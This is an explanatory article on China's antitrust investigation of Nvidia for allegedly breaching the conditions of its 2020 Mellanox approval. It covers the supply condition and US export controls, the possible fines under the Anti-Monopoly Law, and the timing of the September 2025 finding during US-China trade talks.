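# China's antitrust investigation of Nvidia over the conditions on its Mellanox acquisition

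## The 2020 approval of the Mellanox purchase and its seven conditions

In April 2020 China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), allowed the US chip designer Nvidia to buy the networking company Mellanox on seven conditions. In December 2024 SAMR began investigating whether Nvidia had broken them, and on 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). SAMR had not announced its final findings by early December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), and the conditions were still in force.

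### What Nvidia bought

Mellanox was founded in Israel in 1999 and had headquarters in Yokneam, Israel, and Sunnyvale, California. It made network interconnects: adapters that plug into a server, switches that direct traffic between servers, cables, and software that manages the traffic. Some of this equipment used Ethernet, the standard that links most computers in offices and data centers. The rest used InfiniBand, a more specialized supercomputer standard that moves data between machines with very little delay.

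Mellanox connected 297 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, by its own count in the presentation *TOP500 NOVEMBER 2019* (2019). The three fastest used InfiniBand; two were in US national laboratories and the third was in Wuxi, China. Mellanox reported revenue of $1.33 billion for 2019. Its customers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and, in China, those of Alibaba and Tencent, according to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020).

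Nvidia made GPU accelerators, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel and so suit training and running AI models. A large model is too much work for one chip, so engineers split the job among hundreds or thousands. At each training step, the chips must exchange and combine their partial results before continuing. If the network is slow, expensive processors sit idle while they wait for data. Past a certain number of chips, adding more achieves little unless the network is fast enough.

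On 11 March 2019 Nvidia announced its biggest deal up to then, the purchase of Mellanox for $125 a share in cash, or $6.9 billion. The price was 14% above the previous close and beat a reported $6 billion bid from Intel, according to *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion* (Dobush, 2019). CPI, a competition policy news service, said the aim was to strengthen Nvidia's data center and AI business so that it could compete with Intel.

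### Why the deal needed China's approval

SAMR's jurisdiction over the purchase depended on sales, so it applied even though neither company was Chinese. In *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查* (Ni, 2024), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, the competition law specialist Wei Shilin explains that a foreign company must file for approval when the merging parties' sales in China and worldwide reach set amounts. *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators had to clear the purchase before it could go through because Mellanox had sales in China. The United States, the European Union and Mexico also reviewed the deal under their own laws.

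SAMR had reviewed mergers only since 2018, when a government reorganization gave it the antitrust functions of three agencies. The Ministry of Commerce had handled merger review before then. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, SAMR can clear a merger, prohibit it, or clear it subject to conditions, which are legally binding commitments about what the companies will do afterwards. The companies draft these commitments and negotiate them with the regulator. Conditions can be structural, requiring the buyer to sell off a factory or a division, or behavioral, governing how the company treats its customers and rivals. SAMR attached only behavioral conditions to the Mellanox deal.

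Nvidia had reason to worry about the outcome, because two years earlier the US chipmaker Qualcomm had abandoned a $44 billion purchase of NXP Semiconductors when it could not get Chinese approval. Nvidia's review took 358 days. SAMR received the filing on 24 April 2019 but did not formally accept it until 15 August. On 9 February 2020, with the last phase of the review about to expire, the companies withdrew the filing. SAMR accepted a new one three days later, which restarted the review period. Companies often do this in Chinese reviews of chip mergers. The companies submitted their final commitments on 10 April, SAMR approved the deal on 16 April, and it closed on 27 April.

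No other authority had imposed conditions on the purchase. The European Commission decided in December 2019 not to oppose it, and the waiting period under US antitrust law expired, as AIwire's *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China’s Antitrust Authority* (2020) notes. *中国竞争法2020年度回顾* (2021), a review of the year in Chinese competition law by the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, concludes from this that China may impose conditions where no other authority sees a competition problem, and that it looks hardest at technology of strategic importance to China.

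The regulator's statistics fit that reading. Between 2016 and 2020 Chinese authorities completed 2,147 merger reviews and attached conditions in 22 of them, about 1%, according to SAMR's annual enforcement report, *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）* (2021). In semiconductors they attached conditions in 6 of 72 reviews, about 8%. Few companies make any given kind of chip, so chip mergers probably raise real competition problems more often than the average deal, and the higher rate doesn't prove that industrial policy drove the decisions.

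### SAMR's case against an unconditional approval

SAMR examined three product markets. One was GPU accelerators. Another was dedicated network interconnection equipment, the specialized gear that ties supercomputers and large clusters together (English-language law firms usually translate the term as "private" equipment). The last was high-speed Ethernet adapters. It treated all three as worldwide markets while also looking at the effect in China. The law firm Akin Gump set out the market shares from the decision in Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020):

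| Market | Company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network interconnection equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR's concern was what competition lawyers call conglomerate effects. Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so the usual objection to a merger, that it removes a rival, did not apply. But products in separate markets can still go to the same buyer for the same project, and a company that dominates one market may use that position to win sales in the other. In 2020, a Chinese cloud company building an AI cluster had practically no supplier of accelerators except Nvidia, which after the merger would also sell the networking equipment.

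EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) summarizes the four possible harms that SAMR derived from this. The merged company could force customers to buy accelerators and network equipment as a bundle. It could refuse to supply customers, including to punish those who rejected the bundle. It could make its accelerators work less well with other companies' network equipment, or its network equipment work less well with other companies' accelerators. It could also misuse rivals' secrets, because companies that design competing accelerators have to share technical details with the network supplier to make the products work together, and Nvidia would now own that supplier.

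The companies' market shares were very high, and SAMR said newcomers would need a lot of money and time for research and trial production, so customers could not expect an alternative soon. But the harms were predictions about what the merged company might do, and Akin Gump observed that SAMR was more willing than other major antitrust authorities to rely on conglomerate theories. A senior executive at a cloud provider told Caixin that forced bundling was not much of a worry, because both companies' products were selling well anyway. The executive did expect Nvidia, already an aggressive negotiator, to gain bargaining power, and predicted that big buyers such as Alibaba and Huawei would not like it.

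### The five published conditions

The commitments bound Nvidia, Mellanox and the combined company. SAMR published five of the seven.

The condition on bundling covers sales in China of Nvidia's GPU accelerators and Mellanox's high-speed interconnect equipment. Nvidia may not force customers to buy the two together "in any way", or attach other unreasonable terms. It may not stop customers from buying or using either product alone, or hinder them in doing so, and it may not give those who do worse service, prices or software features. Refusing to sell a Chinese buyer accelerators without Mellanox switches would clearly breach the condition, and so would disabling a software feature for customers who use another supplier's network equipment.

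The later dispute centred on the supply condition. In the English version given by Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025), the products "should continue to be supplied to the Chinese market", and the terms must follow the principles of "fairness, reasonableness, and non-discrimination". Lawyers call such terms FRAND. A commentary by the Chinese law firm AnJie, published by Conventus Law (2020), adds that the duty extends to related software and accessories. Cutting off a Chinese customer without a good reason would breach the condition, and so would charging one customer far more than another for the same order. The published summaries set no volume, price or level of performance, and they leave unclear whether Nvidia must treat Chinese buyers as favourably as foreign ones or only treat all Chinese buyers alike.

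The same condition required Nvidia to give customers and distributors the chance to buy up to a year's inventory of accelerators and network equipment on FRAND terms, as CTech's *What's behind China's late investigation into Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox?* also reports. Akin Gump's lawyers knew of no earlier Chinese merger decision with such a right to stockpile. They believed that SAMR wanted to protect buyers in case the United States tightened its export controls, which ban or require licenses for sales of certain advanced technology to China. Caixin reported concern in the market at the time that Mellanox's products might be added to US lists of restricted goods once an American company owned them, though a semiconductor expert in the United States thought this unlikely because Mellanox did its research and development in Israel.

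None of these accounts mentions an exception to the supply condition for sales that another country's law forbids. Akin Gump's lawyers discussed US export restrictions at some length and would have had good reason to mention one. The stockpiling right suggests that SAMR foresaw a conflict with US law and gave customers a buffer against it. Whether there was an exception began to matter in practice when the US government started restricting what Nvidia could sell in China.

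The interoperability condition requires Nvidia's accelerators to keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment to keep working with other companies' accelerators. For example, Nvidia would breach the condition if it released a driver update that, for no technical reason, made its accelerators run slower over a competitor's switches than over Mellanox's. An outsider might have trouble proving that there was no technical reason.

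The next condition required Nvidia to honor Mellanox's commitment to keep two kinds of communication software open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and modify the code. Point-to-point software sends data from one processor to another. Collective communication software handles exchanges among a group of processors, such as when thousands of accelerators add up their partial results during training. Akin Gump found few precedents for this condition and also connected it with fears of tighter US controls. That connection makes sense because Chinese users who already have a copy of the code can keep running and changing it even if the hardware supply is disrupted.

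The last published condition protects other manufacturers' confidential information. Nvidia had to sign confidentiality agreements with rival makers of accelerators and interconnects, store their information separately and train its staff in handling it. According to Akin Gump, Nvidia also had to keep its accelerator and interconnect staff completely separate, with no confidential information passing between them. A Mellanox engineer who showed a competitor's chip specifications to Nvidia's accelerator designers would violate this requirement. The firm thought this came close to making Nvidia run the interconnect business as a separate company. If so, it was a heavy demand, because Nvidia had bought Mellanox to strengthen its data center business as a whole.

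SAMR withheld the other two conditions as confidential information. Akin Gump said this was the first time a published Chinese merger decision had done so, and supposed that national security was the reason. The content of the two conditions was not public until December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel told Congress of a concession about where Mellanox's technology could go.

### Monitoring and release

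SAMR reserved the right to check compliance through its own inspections or through a monitoring trustee, an outside party that watches the company and reports to the regulator. If Nvidia failed to meet its obligations, SAMR would act under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Wei told Ni that supervising a high-technology company under behavioral conditions is difficult in practice, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion over how it keeps its promises. The enforcement record partly supports this. By SAMR's count, officials supervised 48 sets of merger conditions between 2016 and 2020, looked into more than ten complaints about compliance, and imposed a penalty in one case.

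The conditions took effect on 16 April 2020 and have no end date. Nvidia may apply to SAMR to have them lifted after six years, so it has been eligible since April 2026, sixteen months into the investigation. SAMR decides based on the state of competition in the market, and Nvidia must keep complying until it agrees. SAMR has given other companies easier terms. Eight days before the Nvidia decision, it approved the German chipmaker Infineon's purchase of Cypress, another chipmaker, on conditions that expire automatically after five years, as Conventus Law notes. Of the 21 conditional approvals that Akin Gump counted over the previous five years, all but three carried periods of two to five years. SAMR reported lifting 13 sets of conditions between 2016 and 2020.

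## The investigation opens in December 2024: suspected breaches, the law and possible penalties

On 9 December 2024 SAMR announced in a very short statement that it suspected Nvidia of violating the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision on Mellanox. It had opened an investigation "in accordance with the law", as Capital Brief's *China targets Nvidia with antitrust action over Mellanox deal* translates the phrase. The statement did not identify any condition, product, customer or date.

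It also didn't explain how the suspicion had arisen. The competition lawyer Wei Shilin told Ni that the monitoring trustee might have found a problem, or SAMR might have found one in its routine checks. Hsiao (2024), in *China launches antitrust investigation into Nvidia amid escalating US-China chip tensions*, cites the Chinese trade outlet Jiwei, whose sources said the investigation followed complaints that Nvidia had cut off GPU supplies to China from 2022. If so, the case was about the supply condition from the start.

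A week before the announcement, the United States had tightened its export controls, targeting 140 Chinese companies and restricting more chipmaking tools and advanced memory chips, according to Deutsche Welle's *中国对英伟达展开反垄断调查* (2024). The restricted memory was high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to an accelerator fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. China responded by barring exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers need. Deutsche Welle reported that many observers saw the Nvidia investigation as further retaliation. Lim's *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (2024) reports that Linghao Bao, an analyst at the consulting firm Trivium China, thought Beijing was collecting bargaining chips before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

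Chinese state media presented the case as routine. In Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* (2024), a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences calls it a normal regulatory operation that does not target any specific enterprise, even though it is an investigation of one company. Two weeks before SAMR announced the investigation, China's commerce ministry had publicized a friendly meeting in Beijing between a vice minister and an Nvidia executive. SAMR may well have been working on the case before the new US rules came out, since an antitrust file takes time to prepare, but it chose when to announce it.

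Nvidia replied the next day. A spokesperson told Lim that the company "wins on merit", that customers can choose whatever suits them best, and that it honors its commitments everywhere it does business. The remark about choice would answer a charge of bundling. On supply, the spokesperson said only that Nvidia worked hard to provide "the best products we can in every region", and US law limited what it could provide in China. Nvidia's China office told Liao (2024), in *Nvidia Says US Chip Giant Happy to Address Inquiries*, that it would gladly answer the regulator's questions. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% on the day of SAMR's announcement, cutting its market value by some $89 billion.

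### The supply condition and US export controls

When Nvidia accepted the supply condition in 2020, it could still sell its best accelerators in China. That changed in August 2022, when the US government began to require export licenses for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and any system containing them, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). According to Fortune (2025), the H100 was the most powerful AI training chip that anyone could buy outright at the time. A license requirement is less strict than a ban, but a company cannot ship without a license.

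Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist recounts that the US government restricted those too in October 2023, and that Nvidia released another set of modified chips. Starting in April 2025, the best known of these, the H20, needed a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Licenses granted in August 2025 led to only about $60 million in H20 sales. By the end of January 2026, the company described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center computing.

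There are two ways to argue that Nvidia broke its promise by obeying these export rules. The simpler argument is that Nvidia promised to keep supplying its accelerators to China but stopped supplying the strongest ones, and the condition has no known exception for export bans. The other is that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them worse goods because of where they were. An American cloud company could buy an H100, while a Chinese one could buy only an H800 or an H20.

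SAMR seems to have chosen the discrimination argument. According to Nvidia, SAMR's preliminary finding of September 2025 held that the company had discriminated unfairly against customers in China by offering them "degraded products" to comply with US export controls. SAMR's public announcement was a single sentence with no reasons, according to TrendForce's *Beijing Says NVIDIA Violated Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025), so the only detailed account of its reasoning comes from Nvidia. Bloomberg had suggested that the case could depend on discrimination resulting from the US restrictions, as heise online's *China* reports. Antitrust lawyers also saw Nvidia caught between its supply commitments and the export controls, according to TBPN Digest's *China hits Nvidia with antitrust violation tied to Mellanox acquisition* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

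Nvidia could reply that it had no lawful alternative. Its annual report lists fines and criminal sanctions against the company, its officers and its employees among the consequences of breaking trade rules. A supplier that stops shipping to avoid prosecution by its own government has a reason unrelated to exploiting customers, and the condition requires terms to be "reasonable" as well as non-discriminatory. SAMR could answer that Nvidia proposed the commitments itself, when tighter US controls were already a foreseeable risk, and could have asked for an exception then.

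The discrimination argument also depends on which customers SAMR compares, which the published summaries do not specify. If Nvidia only has to treat Chinese buyers alike, it could comply by selling all of them the same slower chip on the same terms, but if it has to treat them as well as foreign buyers, it could not comply after August 2022. Even the narrower duty poses some difficulty, because Nvidia may not supply organizations on the US government's Entity List without a license and therefore had to turn away some Chinese customers while serving others.

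A further objection is that SAMR imposed the conditions to prevent harms that could follow from the merger, such as forced bundling. The merger did not cause the loss to Chinese customers, because the United States would have restricted the H100 whether or not Nvidia had bought a networking company. This looks like the weakest point in SAMR's case, which is easier to defend on the wording of the condition than on its purpose.

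Under the controls, Nvidia could also still sell many Chinese customers the Mellanox products it had promised to supply. In its annual report, Nvidia describes restrictions on its networking products as something the US government "may also impose", though it warns that lost accelerator sales can reduce demand for the network equipment that goes with them.

SAMR opened its case more than two years after the conflict became public in August 2022. The delay doesn't make the legal argument wrong, but it makes it harder to believe that the export controls alone prompted the investigation, unless Jiwei's sources are right and the complaints came late.

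Nvidia now treats the case as a business risk in its securities filings. It tells investors that Chinese regulators have asked about its "sales and efforts to supply the China market" and its Mellanox commitments. If regulators conclude that it broke the terms, Nvidia expects it could face financial penalties, limits on how it does business, or orders covering its networking products and services. It repeated the warning in its quarterly report for the three months to April 2026.

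### Bundling and the other conditions

The day after the announcement, the Chinese broker CITIC Securities said the investigation was mainly aimed at Nvidia's bundled sales, according to Zhitong Finance's *CITIC Securities* (2024). This was the broker's interpretation, since the announcement didn't mention bundling.

Three days before SAMR's announcement, Reuters reported that the European Commission was sending questionnaires to Nvidia's customers and rivals, according to MT Newswires' *Nvidia Under Scrutiny by Europe Regulators for Bundling GPU, Networking Hardware* (2024). The Commission wanted to know whether Nvidia tied its GPUs to other products commercially, through contracts and prices, or technically, through product design. The questionnaires are little evidence of what Nvidia did in China.

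Nvidia sells accelerators and network equipment together, and since the acquisition it has built Mellanox technology into its rack modules, according to heise online's *China launches antitrust investigation against Nvidia*. The bundling condition allows this as long as Chinese customers can also buy each product separately without a penalty. Many of the most tightly integrated systems were never candidates for sale in China. Nvidia lists the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which 72 accelerators work as one machine, and its DGX systems with A100 or H100 chips among the products that need a license. A bundling case would more likely concern the slower chips, for instance if Nvidia had required a customer to buy Mellanox switches to get an allocation of H20s.

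SAMR has published no evidence that Nvidia forced customers to buy bundles, or that it breached the conditions on interoperability, open-source software and rivals' confidential information. Press reports on the opening of the case name no Chinese customer who had to buy a bundle and no competitor whose secrets leaked. SAMR may hold such evidence, since antitrust authorities rarely publish their files during a case. For now, the public record contains facts that could amount to a breach of only one condition, the one on supply.

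### What SAMR could impose

When SAMR approved the deal in 2020, Article 48 of the original Anti-Monopoly Law limited fines for breaking the merger rules to only 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The authority could also order the company to stop the merger, sell shares or assets, or take other steps to restore the situation that existed before the deal.

The amended law took effect on 1 August 2022. Article 58 keeps the orders and raises the fines according to the effect on competition:

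- If the violation restricts competition or may do so, SAMR can fine the company up to 10% of its sales in the previous year.
- If it has no such effect, the limit is 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

Article 63 allows SAMR to multiply a fine by two to five when the circumstances, impact and consequences are all especially serious. Article 59 requires it to consider the nature, extent and duration of the violation, and what the company has done to repair the damage.

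Many news reports gave the range of possible fines as 1% to 10% of sales. The 1% minimum comes from Articles 56 and 57, which cover cartels and abuse of a dominant position, while Article 58 has no minimum. Lawyers do not all agree on which articles are relevant. Mondaq's *Nvidia antitrust violation finding in China signals rising global enforcement risks* cites all three, but stresses that the case concerns breached merger conditions, not the legality of the merger. If SAMR found an abuse of dominance, the fine would be at least 1% of sales, whereas a breach of conditions with no effect on competition could cost Nvidia less than a million dollars.

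Chinese administrative law normally requires a violation to be judged under the rules in force when it took place, unless newer ones are milder. If Nvidia had forced a customer to buy products as a bundle in 2021 and then stopped, the fine would be capped at the old limit of 500,000 yuan. The US restrictions on the A100 and H100 came at the end of August 2022, a few weeks after the amended law took effect. Any breach Nvidia committed by obeying them therefore falls entirely under the new law, which has much larger fines.

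The statute does not specify whether "sales" means Chinese or worldwide sales. Mondaq assumes Chinese sales, and the best-known precedent supports that. In 2015 China fined Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan, then about $975 million, for anticompetitive practices in patent licensing. The fine was 8% of Qualcomm's 2013 revenue in China, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Asserts Commitment to Fair Competition Amid China Antitrust Probe* (2024). The authorities used revenue from 2013, the year they opened the case, rather than 2014, the last full year before the decision.

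Nvidia initially reported $17 billion in revenue from China for the year to January 2025, 13% of its total. Ten percent of that China revenue is $1.7 billion. If SAMR judged the breach especially serious and applied the full multiplier of five, the maximum fine would be $8.5 billion.

The estimated fine depends heavily on which year's revenue is used and how Nvidia counts its China revenue. In late 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which raised its China figure for the same year to $25.0 billion. Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) gives much lower fines because it uses revenue for the year to January 2023.

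| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from China | Maximum at 10% | Maximum with the multiplier of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 (Caixin Global's base) | $5.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| To January 2024, by headquarters | $12.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| To January 2025, as first reported | $17 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| To January 2025, by headquarters | $25.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
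| To January 2026, by headquarters | $19.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $9.8 billion |

The year to January 2024 is a plausible base for a fine because it was Nvidia's last full financial year before the investigation opened. But revenue by customer headquarters includes goods that Chinese companies received in other countries, so it may overstate sales in China. A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue for the year to January 2025 would be far larger, at $13 billion, but the Qualcomm case gives no reason to expect a fine based on worldwide revenue.

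SAMR could legally order Nvidia to undo the deal, which would be more drastic than any of these fines. Nvidia has spent years building Mellanox's technology into its products, and its networking revenue reached $31.4 billion in the year to January 2026, more than four times what it paid for Mellanox. SAMR has no direct power over a business based in Israel and the United States. It could enforce the order only by restricting Nvidia's access to Chinese customers, and US export controls had already taken away much of that access. A requirement to change some practice in China looks more likely.

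### Earlier penalties for breached conditions

The clearest precedent is Western Digital, a US maker of hard disk drives. In 2012 the Ministry of Commerce, which then handled merger reviews, allowed it to buy Hitachi's disk drive business on condition that it keep the two businesses separate. In December 2014 the ministry penalized it for two breaches. One was having several former employees of the Hitachi business in one of its departments, and the other was changing the ownership of an indirect subsidiary. Western Digital said the penalties totaled 600,000 yuan, about $100,000. It also had to reorganize the department. The total exceeded the limit of 500,000 yuan for one violation, so the ministry must have counted the breaches separately.

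On the same day, the ministry also fined Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-owned company, 300,000 yuan for failing to notify it of a deal, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. These fines were trivial for companies of that size, but the old law did not allow much larger ones. An ordinary fine of $1.7 billion for Nvidia would be about 17,000 times what Western Digital paid, mostly because of the 2022 amendment. SAMR therefore has little precedent for setting a large fine in a case of this kind.

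Western Digital's penalty also did little lasting harm to its relations with the ministry. The company said at the time that the ministry was still satisfied with its overall compliance and was considering its request to lift the separation requirement. In October 2015 the ministry lifted part of the requirement, citing changes in the market, according to Davis Polk's *MOFCOM Lifts Many, But Not All, Hold Separate Requirements*.

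## The preliminary finding of September 2025 and the trade talks

On 15 September 2025, nine months after opening the case, SAMR published a one-sentence statement about Nvidia on its website. SAMR said that after a preliminary investigation it had found Nvidia in violation of the Anti-Monopoly Law and of the 2020 decision approving the Mellanox purchase, and that it would now investigate further "in accordance with the law" (English version in Zhitong's *State Administration for Market Regulation*, 2025).

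SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken, what the company had done, when, or to which customers. It also set no date for a final decision. Chan (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* that SAMR mentioned no punishment.

In September 2025 SAMR said that Nvidia had "violated" the law, whereas in December 2024 it had announced only "suspected violations", in the wording of Global Times' *China's top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia over suspected breach* (2024). MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025) took the change to mean that SAMR had reached a preliminary finding of wrongdoing. Saying this publicly would make it awkward for SAMR to clear the company later, but SAMR had not decided how serious the breach was.

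SAMR said that Nvidia had not kept the terms of the 2020 approval, as CNN reported. Several outlets wrongly reported that SAMR had found the acquisition itself illegal, including Trivium China in *SAMR tentatively finds Nvidia violated Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025) and Engadget in the headline *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law*, although the Engadget article correctly mentions the conditions. The confusion probably arose because SAMR named the law and the 2020 decision together, which can look like two offenses. But breaking a merger condition itself violates the Anti-Monopoly Law, so SAMR could have meant a single breach.

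In *Justified and legitimate moves to ensure fair market competition*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, Li (2025) wrote that SAMR had found Nvidia engaging in practices that restricted competition in GPUs and high-performance network equipment. SAMR's sentence doesn't contain that finding, and billions of dollars in fines could depend on it.

### Nvidia's reply and the share price

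An Nvidia spokesperson said, "We comply with the law in all respects," according to Calcalistech's *China rules Nvidia violated antitrust law in Mellanox case*. The Standard's *Nvidia says complies with law after China antitrust finding* also quotes Nvidia's promise in the same reply to keep cooperating with government agencies as they evaluated "the impact of export controls on competition".

SAMR had not mentioned export controls. Nvidia may have brought them up because they are its best defense, or because it had learned from nine months of dealing with the investigators that the case was about them. Nvidia's later account of SAMR's reasoning centers on those controls, which suggests that it already knew this.

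Investors were not very worried. CNN reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2.5% before the US market opened, but they were down only 0.2% by the afternoon, according to Durán, in *China accuses Nvidia of breaking anti-monopoly law during trade talks*. One likely reason is that the market had already discounted much of Nvidia's Chinese business. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown* (Gordon, 2025) reported that Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in China were $2.8 billion in its latest quarter, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, and that the company had left China out of its forecasts.

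### The talks in Madrid

US and Chinese officials were meeting in Madrid that day for their fourth round of trade talks in about four months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the US side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. In May the two governments had suspended most of the steep tariffs they had put on each other's goods, a truce due to expire in November. The agenda also included export controls and the video app TikTok, which its Chinese owner ByteDance had to sell by 17 September or see shut down in the United States.

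The second day of talks began about an hour before SAMR's announcement, according to *China says Nvidia 'violated' antitrust law* (2025). MLex's *Nvidia faces further China probe over antitrust, Mellanox acquisition issues* (2025) carried the statement at 08:44 GMT (10:44 in Madrid).

Bessent called it "poor timing" when the talks ended that day, and said the two sides had discussed it. The next day he told CNBC that the US negotiators had "expressed our disappointment" when they saw the headline. He wasn't sure whether the Chinese negotiators had known about the ruling beforehand, according to Telecomlive's *Expressed dismay to China over Nvidia ruling*. It would be surprising if none of them had, since SAMR answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, in which He Lifeng is a vice premier. But agencies sometimes fail to coordinate, and neither government has published anything that settles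 the point.

The announcement did not derail the talks, which ended that Monday with a framework for moving TikTok to US-controlled ownership, according to *TnT Dispatch* (2025), a newsletter from the Institute for China-America Studies. Greer said the negotiators had "deferred" the other trade topics, according to a CNBC report that Vietnam Star republished. Poddar reports in *Trump's TikTok threat and Nvidia setback shape US-China trade talks* that Bessent said the ruling had no direct link to the progress or outcome of the talks. Neither side announced any immediate concession to Beijing in return for easier treatment of Nvidia.

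Chinese officials said very little about Nvidia. Li Chenggang's closing press briefing dealt with TikTok and US sanctions, and CGTN's *Key takeaways from Chinese team's press briefing after economic, trade talks* (2025) does not mention the company. Li complained that the United States could not ask China to address US concerns while it continued to suppress Chinese companies. In Beijing, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he had no information to share on the talks, and the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2025* (2025), contains no question about Nvidia.

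### Other moves against chip companies

Li Chenggang was complaining about sanctions imposed on Friday 12 September, two days before the talks opened. The US Commerce Department had added 32 organizations to its Entity List that day, 23 of them based in China. ICAS notes that they included two companies that had bought American chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, asked what the United States intended by imposing sanctions "at this moment". Three days later, Bessent made a similar complaint about SAMR's timing.

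MOFCOM responded on Saturday with two investigations. One concerned US discrimination against China's chip industry. The other was an anti-dumping case, which examines whether foreign companies are harming local producers by selling goods at unfairly low prices. It covered certain analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as voltage, from US makers including Texas Instruments. These chips are cheap, common parts that have little to do with AI accelerators.

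Trade law and trade politics are hard to separate in the anti-dumping case. A Chinese industry association had filed the petition on 23 July, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025), seven weeks before the new US sanctions. The petitioners' figures showed imports up 37% between 2022 and 2024 while prices fell 52%, which is the kind of evidence an anti-dumping case needs. So the ministry did not invent the case in response to the sanctions. But when its spokesperson explained the investigation, the MOFCOM transcript shows, they denounced US export controls before discussing prices and imports.

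Two days after SAMR's finding, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it. Nvidia had launched the chip in July as its latest product for China that complied with US rules. Nvidia's shares fell 2.5% in early trading. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, but that the US and Chinese governments had "larger agendas to work out". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) records that Lin, when asked to confirm the report, referred reporters to the "competent authorities" and said that China opposed discriminatory measures on trade and technology.

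If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with the antitrust case. By Nvidia's account, SAMR accused it of failing Chinese customers by offering them inferior chips. In the same week, the internet regulator was telling some of the largest of those customers not to buy such a chip. Officials had already questioned Tencent and ByteDance about their purchases of the H20 and summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in it. The two agencies have different jobs, and none of this excuses a breach that began in 2022, but it makes it harder to believe that Beijing's main concern in September 2025 was to get more Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (Kahn, 2025) points to a competing aim, reporting that China had recently required publicly owned data centers to get more than half their chips from domestic producers.

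On Thursday 18 September, the Financial Times reported that SAMR was dropping its antitrust investigation of Google, according to Reuters. SAMR had opened that case in February, as China responded to new US tariffs, and had never disclosed what it suspected Google of doing. Reuters said the newspaper had cited two people briefed on the decision, and that Google had received no formal notice. The newspaper interpreted the decision as a tactical shift, in which Beijing would concentrate its pressure on Nvidia while showing Washington some flexibility. SAMR might also have dropped the case because it was weak, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing the allegations.

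SAMR opened another case on 10 October, over Qualcomm's recent purchase of Autotalks, a maker of technology that lets vehicles communicate. It again published only a brief statement. Bloomberg Law's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm's Autotalks Deal* (2025) noted that the announcement came shortly before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

### Leverage or ordinary enforcement

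The best evidence that Beijing used the Nvidia case as leverage comes from *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws* (Wu and Leng, 2025), a Financial Times report published on the day of the finding. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Wu and Leng that SAMR had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and released it when it did to strengthen China's position in the talks. This is the only direct testimony about motive. Wu and Leng do not name the two sources or say whether they worked for the government. If they did, the sources may have wanted Washington to think the timing was deliberate.

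George Chen of the consulting firm The Asia Group told CNBC that the extended investigation was "clearly part of negotiation tactics" meant to show Washington that Beijing could be tough. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described how such tactics can work. China had restricted exports of critical minerals and magnets, and Washington had then removed some of its own controls on technology exports. Cutler expected Beijing to want something in return for lifting its latest measures too. An open antitrust case would suit this approach well, because SAMR can threaten a large fine for as long as the case lasts, and China would lose little by dropping the threat.

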